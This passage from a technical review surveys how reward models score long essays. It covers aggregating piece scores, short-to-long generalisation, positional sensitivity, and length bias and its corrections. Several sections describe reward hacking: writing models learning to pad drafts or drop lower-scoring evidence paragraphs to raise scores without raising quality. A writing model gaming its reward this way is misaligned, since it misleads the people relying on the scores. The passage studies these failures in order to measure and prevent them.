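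The distinction matters for best-of-N selection, where one model has usually written all the drafts, so a detector has little basis for telling them apart. The evidence that WQRM learnt more than how to detect AI text is better for paragraphs. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, Pangram got 47.3% and the combined WQRM got 67.3%. On LAMP-test, the figures were 56.5% and 72.6%. The benchmark has no similar test for long texts by human writers.

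Results from PrefBERT, another model trained on short rated texts (a few sentences to a paragraph), add a little support. According to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, it remained reliable on varied long passages. People also preferred responses from writing models trained with PrefBERT to those from models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Those two older measures score a text by how closely it resembles a reference answer, so outperforming them is only weak evidence that PrefBERT can judge essays.

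### Splitting an essay into pieces

A team can split a long essay into pieces of about the training length, score each piece with the model, and combine the scores. OpenAI used a related method in 2021 to summarise books, first summarising short parts and then summarising the summaries.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) split news articles into paragraphs to score them with WQRM. The articles, some by journalists and others by language models, averaged 871 words. Professional copy-editors had judged whether each article was "slop", meaning low-quality text that seems to come from an AI, and had marked passages with faults such as irrelevance, repetition or an unsuitable tone.

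WQRM tended to give lower scores to articles with more faults. Its scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the yes-or-no slop labels and 0.48 with the number of marked passages. Both correlations are modest, but no model could closely match the yes-or-no labels because they were so inconsistent. On news articles, agreement between pairs of copy-editors on these labels ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

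The number of marked passages is more informative, but it depended partly on the copy-editor: one marked an average of 12.6 passages per article and another marked 3.7. Long articles also have more room for faults. Adjusting for the copy-editor might have raised the 0.48, while counting faults per 100 words might have raised or lowered it.

Shaib and colleagues don't explain how they combined the paragraph scores into one score per article. They also don't report scores for whole articles, so their results can't show whether splitting helped.

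Splitting at every paragraph break can also make the pieces too short, because news paragraphs often contain only a sentence or two. If an 871-word article has 20 paragraphs, they average 44 words, well below the 150-word minimum in WQRM's training data. The study's other texts, answers to search queries, averaged only 55 words, and WQRM's correlations there were 0.15 and 0.19. Those answers differ from articles in more than length, but the low correlations are a reason to be cautious about scoring short pieces. Joining neighbouring paragraphs into pieces of 150 to 400 words is safer and would divide an 871-word article into three to five pieces.

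Even a piece of the right length can get the wrong score when the model scores it without the rest of the essay. If the third piece begins, "The second objection is harder to answer," a reader of the whole essay knows what the first objection was, but the model may score the piece too low because it starts abruptly. The model is just as likely to score a piece too high, since a conclusion that contradicts the introduction may read well by itself.

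### Comparing two essays section by section

A pair-trained model can also compare two essays section by section, starting with their introductions. The essay that wins more of these comparisons wins overall. Each input then holds two short texts, as in training, so this method might have helped the pair-trained WQRM with the long stories.

Two essays rarely cover the same topics in the same order. One writer may discuss the cost of opening the library on Sundays in the second section and another in the fifth, so comparing sections by position would match a discussion of cost with one of staffing. Matching sections by topic helps when the assignment dictates a structure, as with a lab report. Otherwise, the team can compare every section of one essay with every section of the other. For two essays with four sections each, that takes 16 comparisons, or 32 if the model compares each pair in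 both orders.

Counting wins also discards the size of each win. Suppose the sections of essay A deserve scores of 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 and 4, and those of essay B deserve 7, 7, 7 and 8. Essay A wins three of the four sections, but its average is 6.3 and B's is 7.3. If the model returns a probability for each comparison, averaging the probabilities is fairer, because the three near-ties then favor A only slightly.

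### Mean, minimum or sum

A team that scores each piece separately has to decide how to combine the scores. Each common method favours a different kind of essay.

| Essay | Piece scores | Mean | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Uneven | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Longer and weaker | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

The mean gives the even essay and the uneven one the same score. Some readers would prefer the uneven essay for its three excellent pieces, while others would find that the weak piece ruins it, particularly if that piece contains the main argument. The minimum ranks the even essay above the uneven one, but it also ranks the weaker essay of all 6s above the uneven one. The sum ranks the longest essay first because it has an extra piece.

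Summing the scores of an essay's pieces is safe only when every essay has the same number of pieces, and then it ranks them the same way the mean does. Used as a training reward, a sum would teach the writing model to keep adding passable paragraphs. If length matters, it is better to reward it separately. Wu and colleagues did this for very long texts, with separate rewards for writing quality, keeping to a target length, and format. They scaled the rewards to be comparable within the group of drafts before averaging them, so that length or format couldn't overwhelm quality.

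The minimum has the opposite bias. Suppose every piece of an essay deserves a 7 and the model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest score will average about 6.0 for an essay of 4 pieces, 5.6 for 8 pieces and 5.2 for 16. The longer essay gets a lower minimum only because it has more chances of a low score by chance. Under the same assumptions, the mean stays at 7 and becomes more reliable as the number of pieces grows.

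The mean is therefore the most sensible default, reported with the lowest piece score so that a person can check that passage. If the pieces differ in length, their scores need to be weighted by word count. For example, if a 50-word piece scores 4 and a 350-word piece scores 8, the plain mean is 6 and the weighted mean is 7.5. Even with weighting, removing any below-average piece raises the mean. A plain paragraph of evidence might score 6 in an essay whose other paragraphs score 8, and a writing model trained to maximize the mean would learn to leave the evidence out.

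The mean, minimum and sum don't depend on the order of the pieces. If a team scores the pieces once and then moves the conclusion before the introduction, the essay's overall score stays the same.

A model that reads the whole essay could detect bad order, though one trained on paragraphs may not have learnt to. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models assemble stories largely from random passages of published books. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, GPT-4.1 judged 81% of the stories coherent, compared with 100% of the stories Gemini wrote in the usual way. The assembled stories still scored higher (9.27 to 6.41) on a measure that combines novelty with a score from a reward model by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

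The assembled stories were also more varied, and people preferred them in direct comparisons, so that result doesn't prove that coherence has no effect on the reward model's scores. In another test, short runs of words strung together at random were as varied as the assembled stories but scored 15 times lower on the same measure. The reward model therefore seems to give broken sentences lower scores, but neither result shows whether it would do the same for paragraphs in the wrong order.

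### Three simple tests

A team can test its scoring method without collecting new human judgements by damaging essays in ways that nearly every reader would dislike and checking whether the scores fall. If the method combines separate piece scores, the team can calculate the result in advance. The table uses the uneven essay, whose pieces score 8, 8, 8 and 4.

| Change to the essay | Mean | Minimum | Sum |
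|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Shuffle the pieces | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Duplicate a piece that scored 8 | 7.2 | 4 | 36 |
| Delete a piece that scored 8 | 6.7 | 4 | 20 |
| Delete the piece that scored 4 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Repeating a good piece raises both the mean and the sum, and no method lowers the score for the repetition. Deleting any piece lowers the sum, even when the deletion improves the essay, while deleting a good piece leaves the minimum unchanged.

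If the model reads the whole essay, the team has to run the tests because the results aren't known in advance. The team could take 50 good essays, make one damaged copy of each, and count how often the original scores higher. If the original scores higher in 40 of the 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 67% to 89%, so the model ranks the pairs correctly more often than not but still gets many wrong.

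The choice of essays and paragraphs affects what each test can show:

- Shuffling works best on essays whose argument builds from one paragraph to the next. A piece that lists four separate reasons for opening the library on Sundays may survive it almost unharmed.
- Duplication is the clearest test of the three, since hardly anyone wants to read the same paragraph twice. It also makes the essay longer, so a model that dislikes long texts could pass for the wrong reason. Adding a new and relevant paragraph to another copy would reveal this.
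- Deletion needs a paragraph that later ones depend on, such as the one that introduces the main evidence. Cutting a digression might improve the essay.

Deleting the final paragraph also tests for truncation. If the score doesn't change, even in the last decimal place, the model's input almost certainly didn't include that paragraph. The team can then delete more text from the end until the score changes, which shows roughly where the input was cut off.

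A whole-text score that passes these tests can be used alongside the mean of the piece scores, since scoring an essay both ways takes little compute with a model of WQRM's size. When the two methods rank a pair of essays differently, likely reasons include structure, which only the whole-text score can reflect, and an error caused by length. A person should read those pairs, or a stronger general language model should compare the two essays in both orders.

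## What experiments show about training on short texts and judging long ones

A reward model trained on short texts can score a whole essay at once only if what it learnt still holds for long texts. Huang and colleagues tested this most directly, by training reward models on texts of different lengths and evaluating them all on long responses. Their sequence classifiers did about equally well whichever length they had trained on, but their generative reward models did better after training on longer texts.

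### The test set

Huang and colleagues tested the models on Long-form RewardBench, which covers five kinds of task. More than 15 language models wrote the responses.

| Task | Source of the requests | Preferred responses, average tokens | Rejected responses, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering open questions | Quora | 1,463 | 1,013 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | RAGBench | 995 | 640 |
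| Chat | Conversations with chatbots | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing (articles, stories, reports) | LongWriter-6k | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Mathematical reasoning | DeltaBench | 6,182 | 5,878 |

The preferred responses in the writing task average about 2,100 words, the length of a substantial student essay.

Language models made the labels for every task except mathematics. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses against them. The researchers then picked one response at random as the preferred one, along with three that had scored lower. They kept these four responses only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the preferred one was clearly better than each of the others. In mathematics, a correct solution counted as better than an incorrect one.

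A reward model passes a best-of-four item only if it places the preferred response above all three rejected ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The mathematics items are pairs, because it was hard to find three wrong solutions for every right one. Guessing on the whole test would score about 32%. (The paper gives a total of 1,816 items, but the counts for the five tasks add up to fewer than 1,600.)

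Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that it is circular to test language models as judges against labels made by language models. A judge could score well by sharing the labelling models' preferences. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since it agreed with the final labels on only 60.9% of items, the lowest score among the 22 leading models that Huang and colleagues list. But the objection still matters for essays, because nobody checked whether human readers would have preferred the same responses.

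### Varying the length of the training texts

For the training experiment, Huang and colleagues made 30,000 new preference pairs with the same labelling process. They divided the pairs into four groups by length, trained classifiers and generative models on each group, and tested every model on Long-form RewardBench. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed whatever the length of the training pairs. The generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer pairs. Those built on Qwen models did much better than those built on Llama models.

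This is encouraging for a team that has only short training texts and plans to use a classifier. But the experiment changed only the length. Its models were trained on preference pairs and then chose between responses, so it doesn't test a classifier trained on graded scores. WQRM was trained on scores for shorter texts and then tested on pairs of long stories. It picked the better story in 80.6% of pairs, but there were only 72 pairs.

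Another reason for caution is that the same process produced the training and test labels. A classifier could therefore do well at every length by learning a simple pattern in the labelling models' judgments, such as a tendency to favour detail. If human readers of a long essay care more about how the argument develops, a classifier trained on short texts could miss that without losing accuracy on this test.

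The four groups probably also differed in more than length. People ask for different things when they want 300 words than when they want 3,000, and a group of longer texts gives a model more text to learn from even if it has the same number of pairs. Either difference could help explain why the generative models improved.

*LongRM* reports a similar contrast between generative models and classifiers, although it varied the length of the documents supplied with a question, not the length of the response. Training on material of up to 128,000 tokens raised the average scores of four generative models by 5 to 16 points. The same kind of data raised the scores of two classifiers by only about 2 points. The researchers suggest that the classifiers had less room to improve and needed more data.

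Much of the generative models' gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format. Before the extra training, most of the models in *LongRM* scored below random guessing. Two of the comparison models scored exactly 0% on pairs with 16,000 tokens or more of source material, where random guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that they weren't producing usable answers. Long inputs didn't lower every model's score. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61% with 4,000 tokens of material to 81% with 128,000.

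An earlier method, *S2L-RM* (2024), avoids long inputs instead of training on them. A fact-checking model first selects responses that stay close to a reference response. An ordinary reward model then judges the selected responses with only a short question as context. This helps when the supporting documents are long, but it doesn't shorten the response, so it is of little use for long essays.

### A test with human preferences

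Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with human labels in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They took SHP, a dataset of responses written and compared by people, and cut every response down to its opening. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each version of the dataset, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested the reward models on the complete responses in RewardBench.

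| Share of each training response kept | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| Half | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| A third | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| A quarter | 67.1% | 52.7% |

Removing half of each response made no meaningful difference. Keeping only a quarter lowered overall accuracy by 3 points, but it brought accuracy close to guessing on Chat-Hard, a category of mostly pairs in which the worse answer looks appealing but fails to follow the instructions. Qi and colleagues had first run the experiment on three datasets of mostly machine-written responses, where keeping only a quarter lowered overall accuracy more, by 6 to 10 points, but lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard by only 1 to 4 points.

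Cutting responses short has an advantage over sorting them by length, because the requests, the writers and the preferences stay the same. But the first quarter of an answer lacks the ending that a complete short answer has. The people who chose between the responses had also seen them in full, so the model was trained to predict judgements based partly on text it wasn't given.

The test responses were short, too. Chen and colleagues report that responses in RewardBench average 195 tokens, or about 150 words. Qi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the opening of a short answer often reveals which answer people will prefer. An essay may depend much more on its later paragraphs, where the writer answers objections and reaches a conclusion. Qi and colleagues also warn that models trained on openings may improve on benchmarks while moving away from what people value.

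### PrefBERT and graded scores

PrefBERT, like the score-trained WQRM, was trained on graded scores. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* describes it as reliable on varied long passages, but those passages are a few hundred words long.

PrefBERT is a small ModernBERT model with 150 million parameters. Its input is a reference answer followed by the answer to be judged. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. They rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, and trained the model to minimise squared error.

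They then trained two small Qwen writing models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using PrefBERT's scores as the reward. Like Wu and colleagues in *LongWriter-Zero*, they compared each draft's reward with the average for its group. The requests came from three datasets whose responses average 185 words, and they capped new responses at 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. After training, the larger model's responses averaged 258 words.

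Four of the researchers rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. The table gives the average ratings for the larger writing model.

| Reward used in training | Reddit questions (ELI5) | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 3.31 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.40 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| BERTScore | 2.95 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
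| A pair-trained reward model | 2.30 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| PrefBERT | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

PrefBERT did best on all three datasets. The paper reports 3.36 as PrefBERT's overall average, which must be a mistake if it covers the same ratings, because none of the three dataset averages is below 3.5. The pair-trained model did badly mainly because it rewarded length, and its writing model produced answers averaging 710 words.

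These results support using PrefBERT as a reward for answers of a few paragraphs. The researchers don't test it on essays or report how its accuracy changes with length. Many of its training answers were already over 150 tokens, so the shift to answers of 258 words was small.

PrefBERT's need for a reference answer is another obstacle. Answers to a factual question can often be checked against a reference, but two excellent essays on opening the library on Sundays may make few of the same points. A model trained to compare answers with a reference could give the more original essay a lower score.

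### Where in the text the error comes

A reward model may process a whole essay and still respond more to some parts than to others. To test this, Huang and colleagues took 100 non-mathematical requests from their benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each response and inserted a false statement or harmful phrase in one, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same point in the other. They tested whether the reward model preferred the correct or harmless copy.

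There was one insertion point per 1,000 tokens of text, so the eight lengths give 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertion points per request. With 100 requests and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs, the total the researchers report. This suggests that each pair contained a single error, which would be a much smaller part of an 8,000-token text than of a 1,000-token one.

The test covered one generative model, GPT-4o, and one sequence classifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a text than at the beginning or end. Length affected the classifier's accuracy much less, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones.

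*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models checking financial documents caught errors best in the final third, next best in the opening third, and worst in the middle. A false claim in the middle of an essay may therefore lower a generative model's score less than the same claim in the conclusion.

The classifier's preference for the end is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on pairs that begin with the same instruction and differ only afterwards taught it to concentrate on the later part of its input. But that would not fully explain why it missed early errors in responses of several thousand tokens, because those errors also come after the instruction.

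Another possible cause is the classifier's design. Classifiers usually compute their score from the representation of the last token, which may carry more information about recent text than about the opening. WQRM and PrefBERT combine the representations of all their tokens, so they may not have the same weakness. The experiment tested only one classifier, so others may behave differently.

A team can check its own model by inserting the same false sentence near the beginning, middle and end of 50 essays and comparing how much the scores fall. The sentence should harm the essay equally in each position, so a self-contained factual error works better than a false statistic that the rest of the argument relies on, which does more harm in the second paragraph than in the ninth.

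### When the answer format causes the failure

Generative models did much worse on Long-form RewardBench when they scored each response separately than when they saw all the candidates and picked the best.

| Model | Whole test: scoring | Whole test: selection | Writing: scoring | Writing: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
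| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% | 36.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% | 40.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% | 25.0% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 58.9% (see below) | 74.4% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

Ties account for at least part of the gap. If a model gives both the preferred response and one rejected response a 9, Huang and colleagues count the item as wrong, even if the other two scored 5. Breaking that tie at random would pick the preferred response half the time. On the task of answering from retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 6.8% of items right by scoring, far below the 25% expected from a model that can't tell the responses apart but never gives equal scores.

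The low results from scoring are therefore weak evidence that generative models can't grade long texts. They do show that giving each draft one whole-number score is a poor way to pick a winner, because two drafts can tie. Sequence classifiers almost never produce ties because their scores have many decimal places.

The scoring results for Claude Opus 4 are inconsistent. Its five task scores run from 66.4% to 82.5%, so their average can't be the reported 58.9%. Weighting them by the number of items in each task gives about 73.4%. If the task scores are right, the model did almost as well scoring each response separately as it did at selection.

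On the four best-of-four tasks, Huang and colleagues tested three generative models trained specifically as judges. They found that most had learnt to choose between two texts and struggled to answer in any other form. One of them, Selene-1-Mini, gave invalid answers 71.2% of the time when scoring and 7.9% when selecting. Its accuracy was 25.6% when scoring and 57.3% when selecting.

If those scoring figures cover the same items, Selene-1-Mini was right on almost nine in ten of the items for which it gave a valid answer. Those items may have been easier than average, but its low score clearly comes more from the format than from poor judgement of long texts. A team that moves a generative judge from pairs to scores, or from two drafts to eight, should count invalid answers and ties separately from wrong choices.

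### Do reward models do worse on long texts?

Huang and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that current reward models lag significantly on long texts. The 22 leading models they list average 70.2% on Long-form RewardBench and 71.7% on RewardBench 2, a general test whose responses average 312 tokens. Responses in Long-form RewardBench are about ten times as long, yet the average score is only 1.5 points lower, and seven of the models scored higher there than on RewardBench 2.

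The gap is far larger against the original RewardBench, where the 16 models with published scores average 89%, compared with 69% on the long test, but the change of format could explain nearly the whole drop. In the original, a model has to pick the better of two responses, while in the long test it mostly has to pick the best of four. A model that picks the better response in 89% of pairs would rank the best response above all three others about 70% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.70).

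That doesn't prove length is harmless, because the tests also differ in their requests and labels. In Long-form RewardBench, most of the preferred responses came from leading commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models. Large differences in quality could make up for the difficulty of reading longer texts. The preferred responses were also longer on average, which helps any model that favors longer responses.

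The answers in *LFQA-E* are much shorter but closer in quality. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of answers to questions from Reddit and Chinese examinations. They chose human answers with similar marks or upvotes, and machine answers from two models of similar ability. Annotators with relevant training used a reference answer to compare the answers for accuracy and completeness, and could call them equal.

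The table compares three judges on the four tests. For *LFQA-E*, it uses the English questions and leaves out the ties.

| Test | Average response | Choice | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Gemma 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 195 tokens | Best of two | 93.1% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 312 tokens | Mostly best of four | 71.8% | 75.3% | 64.9% |
| Long-form RewardBench | about 3,000 tokens | Mostly best of four | 68.2% | 69.9% | 60.9% |
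| *LFQA-E* | about 245 words or tokens | Best of two | 56.7% | 58.2% | 66.3% |

The two Skywork classifiers were right on more than 90% of pairs in RewardBench but on fewer than 60% in *LFQA-E*, although the answers in both are of broadly similar length. Their *LFQA-E* scores were even lower than their scores on the long test, where guessing is much less likely to succeed. Expert standards and small differences in quality seem to have lowered their accuracy more than thousands of extra tokens did. Part of the drop may come from the reference answers, which Fan and colleagues gave to every judge and which these classifiers had probably not learnt to use.

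With ties included, a separate group of three annotators with doctorates matched the English labels 83.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5. Models rarely called two answers equal. GPT-4o did best of the seven that Fan and colleagues compared on this point, and it recognised only 9.2% of the English ties.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on much longer texts labeled by people. Their benchmark covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other documents that average about 9,250 tokens. For creative writing, they used 526 items from WritingPreferenceBench, the test set in *Beyond Correctness*. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time, GLM-5.1 59.1%, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B 63.9% when it reasoned first. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but didn't help the other two.

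Stronger models have come out since that study, so these figures are not the limit of what current models can do. The figures also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the benchmark has no shorter versions of the same texts.

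## Telling quality apart from length

A reward model that can process a 2,400-word essay may still score it too high because it is long. This length bias matters most when the model compares essays of different lengths.

### How length bias arises

Longer texts are often better, because a writer with more to say usually writes more. In many preference datasets, the longer text therefore wins more than half the time, so a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring longer texts higher.

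Suppose the longer text wins 60% of the training pairs. A model that uses only length does best by giving the longer text a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 in the Bradley–Terry formula. This lowers its average loss only from 0.69 to 0.67, but a model may still learn to favor length because length is easy to detect, while the qualities that persuaded the judges are subtle and vary from pair to pair. Training on graded scores can create the same bias if longer paragraphs tend to have higher scores.

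The link a reward model learns between length and quality can fail when lengths change. Among essays written to a strict word limit, length is almost no guide to quality. Among much longer essays, length may affect the score too much. If a model has learnt to add 0.5 points for each doubling of length, a 400-word paragraph scores 0.7 points more than a 150-word one because of length alone. If the model applies the same rule to a 2,400-word essay, the essay gains 1.3 points over the 400-word paragraph. A writing model trained on these scores can also learn to pad its drafts. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

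### Early evidence

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed that a slight imbalance toward longer responses in the data can become a strong length bias in the model. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs and measured how often the longer response won in each set. They also had the models score eight responses to the same request and checked how closely the scores followed length.

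| Training data | Longer response wins | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, compared by people | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Technical questions, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Conversations, with machine-made labels | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlation was highest for the general questions, although the longer response won only 55.7% of those pairs. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy pairs dominated training. The models gave the two responses nearly equal scores in most pairs. When a model scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when that choice was wrong.

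Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train writing models. On the general questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained for the general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's responses to the original model's in 56% to 64% of cases, almost the same as after training with the real reward models (58% to 63%). Even if the judges favoured length, that can't fully explain the result, because on two of the three datasets, picking the longest of eight responses from the original model produced even longer text but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

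*ODIN* (2024) reports an ordinary reward model's accuracy on conversations that people had ranked. The model was right on 86.8% of pairs when people preferred the longer response, but on only 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one. Its overall accuracy of 70.1% hid this failure because people preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs.

Language models that compare texts can also favor longer ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's responses to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference responses. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the reference responses, so its win rate was 50% by definition. When the researchers told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

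### Later findings

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whichever version it sees. An older model did better with the wordy version. Several newer ones did worse with it, although their developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for length. A team therefore has to check whether its own model favours long essays or penalises them.

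General language models still tended to give longer essays higher marks in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 study led from the University of Cambridge. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities, the same essays mentioned in the section on graded scores. The models also tended to give higher marks to essays with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. All four effects were small but statistically significant, and vocabulary had the strongest effect on the models' combined marks. The same features had almost no relationship with the official marks, which humans gave.

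ai@cam, which funded the project, concludes that the AI marks were oversensitive to surface features rather than to the quality of academic reasoning. The evidence for the first part of this claim is stronger, because the researchers didn't measure reasoning separately. They also didn't test whether adding words to an essay raised its mark, so the models may have been rewarding something that often comes with length, such as wider coverage of the topic. Random error in the human marks would also weaken any relationship with length. Still, if length had mattered much to the human markers, some effect should have appeared across 761 essays.

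Length doesn't always explain why training with a reward model improves responses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and another on chat requests, with a Skywork reward model scoring its responses. They then tested both on open-ended requests, using a language model to compare the copies' responses with reference responses.

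| Test | Chat-trained copy | Mathematics-trained copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, unadjusted | 79.4% | 64.2% | 15.2 points |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for length and formatting | 77.0% | 62.8% | 14.2 points |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 68.8% | 30.8% | 38.0 points |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 61.2% | 29.9% | 31.3 points |

The chat-trained copy wrote longer responses than the mathematics-trained copy, with a median of 970 tokens against 734 on Arena-Hard. But the adjustments removed less than a fifth of its lead on either test. The original Qwen model also wrote longer AlpacaEval responses than the mathematics-trained copy and scored far lower, so length alone wasn't enough to win. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained copy first. Both judges were language models, so these results don't show that human readers would agree.

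### Checking against "longer wins"

The easiest test for length bias is to always pick the longer text and count how often this rule is right. It would be right for 66% of pairs in *ODIN*'s data, so the ordinary reward model's 70.1% accuracy is only about four points better. A team should report this baseline beside its model's accuracy, and give separate figures for pairs where the longer text was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was.

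In every pair in the *BiasReducer* (2026) test set, a person preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, so one that has overcorrected for length bias could look excellent. A team should therefore also test pairs with similar differences in length in which people preferred the longer response.

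### Balancing the training pairs

One remedy is to train only on pairs whose texts are about equally long. Another is to balance the pairs by removing some until longer and shorter texts win equally often, as *LitBench* did with Reddit stories. Balancing keeps more variety but can still discard a lot of data. If the longer text wins 65% of the time, balancing removes at least 30% of all pairs.

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 for general questions and from 0.55 to −0.09 for technical ones, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 for conversations. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. Some loss was unavoidable if the test pairs still favoured longer responses, because the model could no longer benefit from that pattern. In *LitBench*, balancing raised accuracy, but the test pairs were balanced too.

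Singhal and colleagues had better results when they added training pairs that ranked a response to the given prompt above a response to a different prompt. Correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. These pairs teach a model to value relevance, so they may help less when all the essays already answer the question.

### A separate output for length

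*ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs that together must predict which response people preferred. Extra loss terms push one output to follow length as closely as possible and the other to have no correlation with it. After training, *ODIN* discards the length output and uses the other as the reward.

This reduced the rank correlation with length from 0.42 to 0.01. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people preferred the shorter response, the model was still right only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%.

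These figures imply that the corrected model picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A likely reason is that the correlation mixed responses to different requests. If long responses to difficult requests get low scores and short responses to easy ones get high scores, the overall correlation can be zero even when the model favours the longer of two responses to the same request. A team choosing between essays on one prompt should therefore measure the correlation separately for each prompt and average the results.

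### Adjusting scores afterwards

A team can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores. Suppose essay A has 1,200 words and scores 6.9, while essay B has 2,400 words and scores 7.2. In a larger set of essays, the model's scores rise by 0.5 points with each doubling of length. The adjustment is:

adjusted score = score − 0.5 × log₂(essay's words / reference words)

If the reference length is A's 1,200 words, A's score stays at 6.9. B is twice as long, so its score drops by 0.5, from 7.2 to 6.7, and A now wins. Using 2,400 words as the reference would raise A to 7.4 and leave B at 7.2, so A would still win by 0.2.

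Any length effect above 0.3 points per doubling reverses the order, so an estimate of 0.5 that could be wrong by 0.25 isn't precise enough to settle this comparison.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lets the effect of length on the score differ between short and long responses. The method estimates the average score at each length, giving most weight to responses of similar length, and subtracts that average from each response's score. It needs no new human judgements. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, with larger gains for the more biased models. It needs many texts at every length, so fitting a single slope is more practical for a small set of essays.

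Dubois and colleagues adjusted a judge's choices instead of its scores. They fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the chatbot being tested, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the difference in length to zero to estimate which chatbot would have won at equal length. This narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the three instructions about detail from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. Across chatbots, the correlation between win rates and a ranking based on public votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

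Adjustments for length can also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's weaker responses to a few characters, its win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after, because the formula counted the poor results as an effect of short length. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2%.

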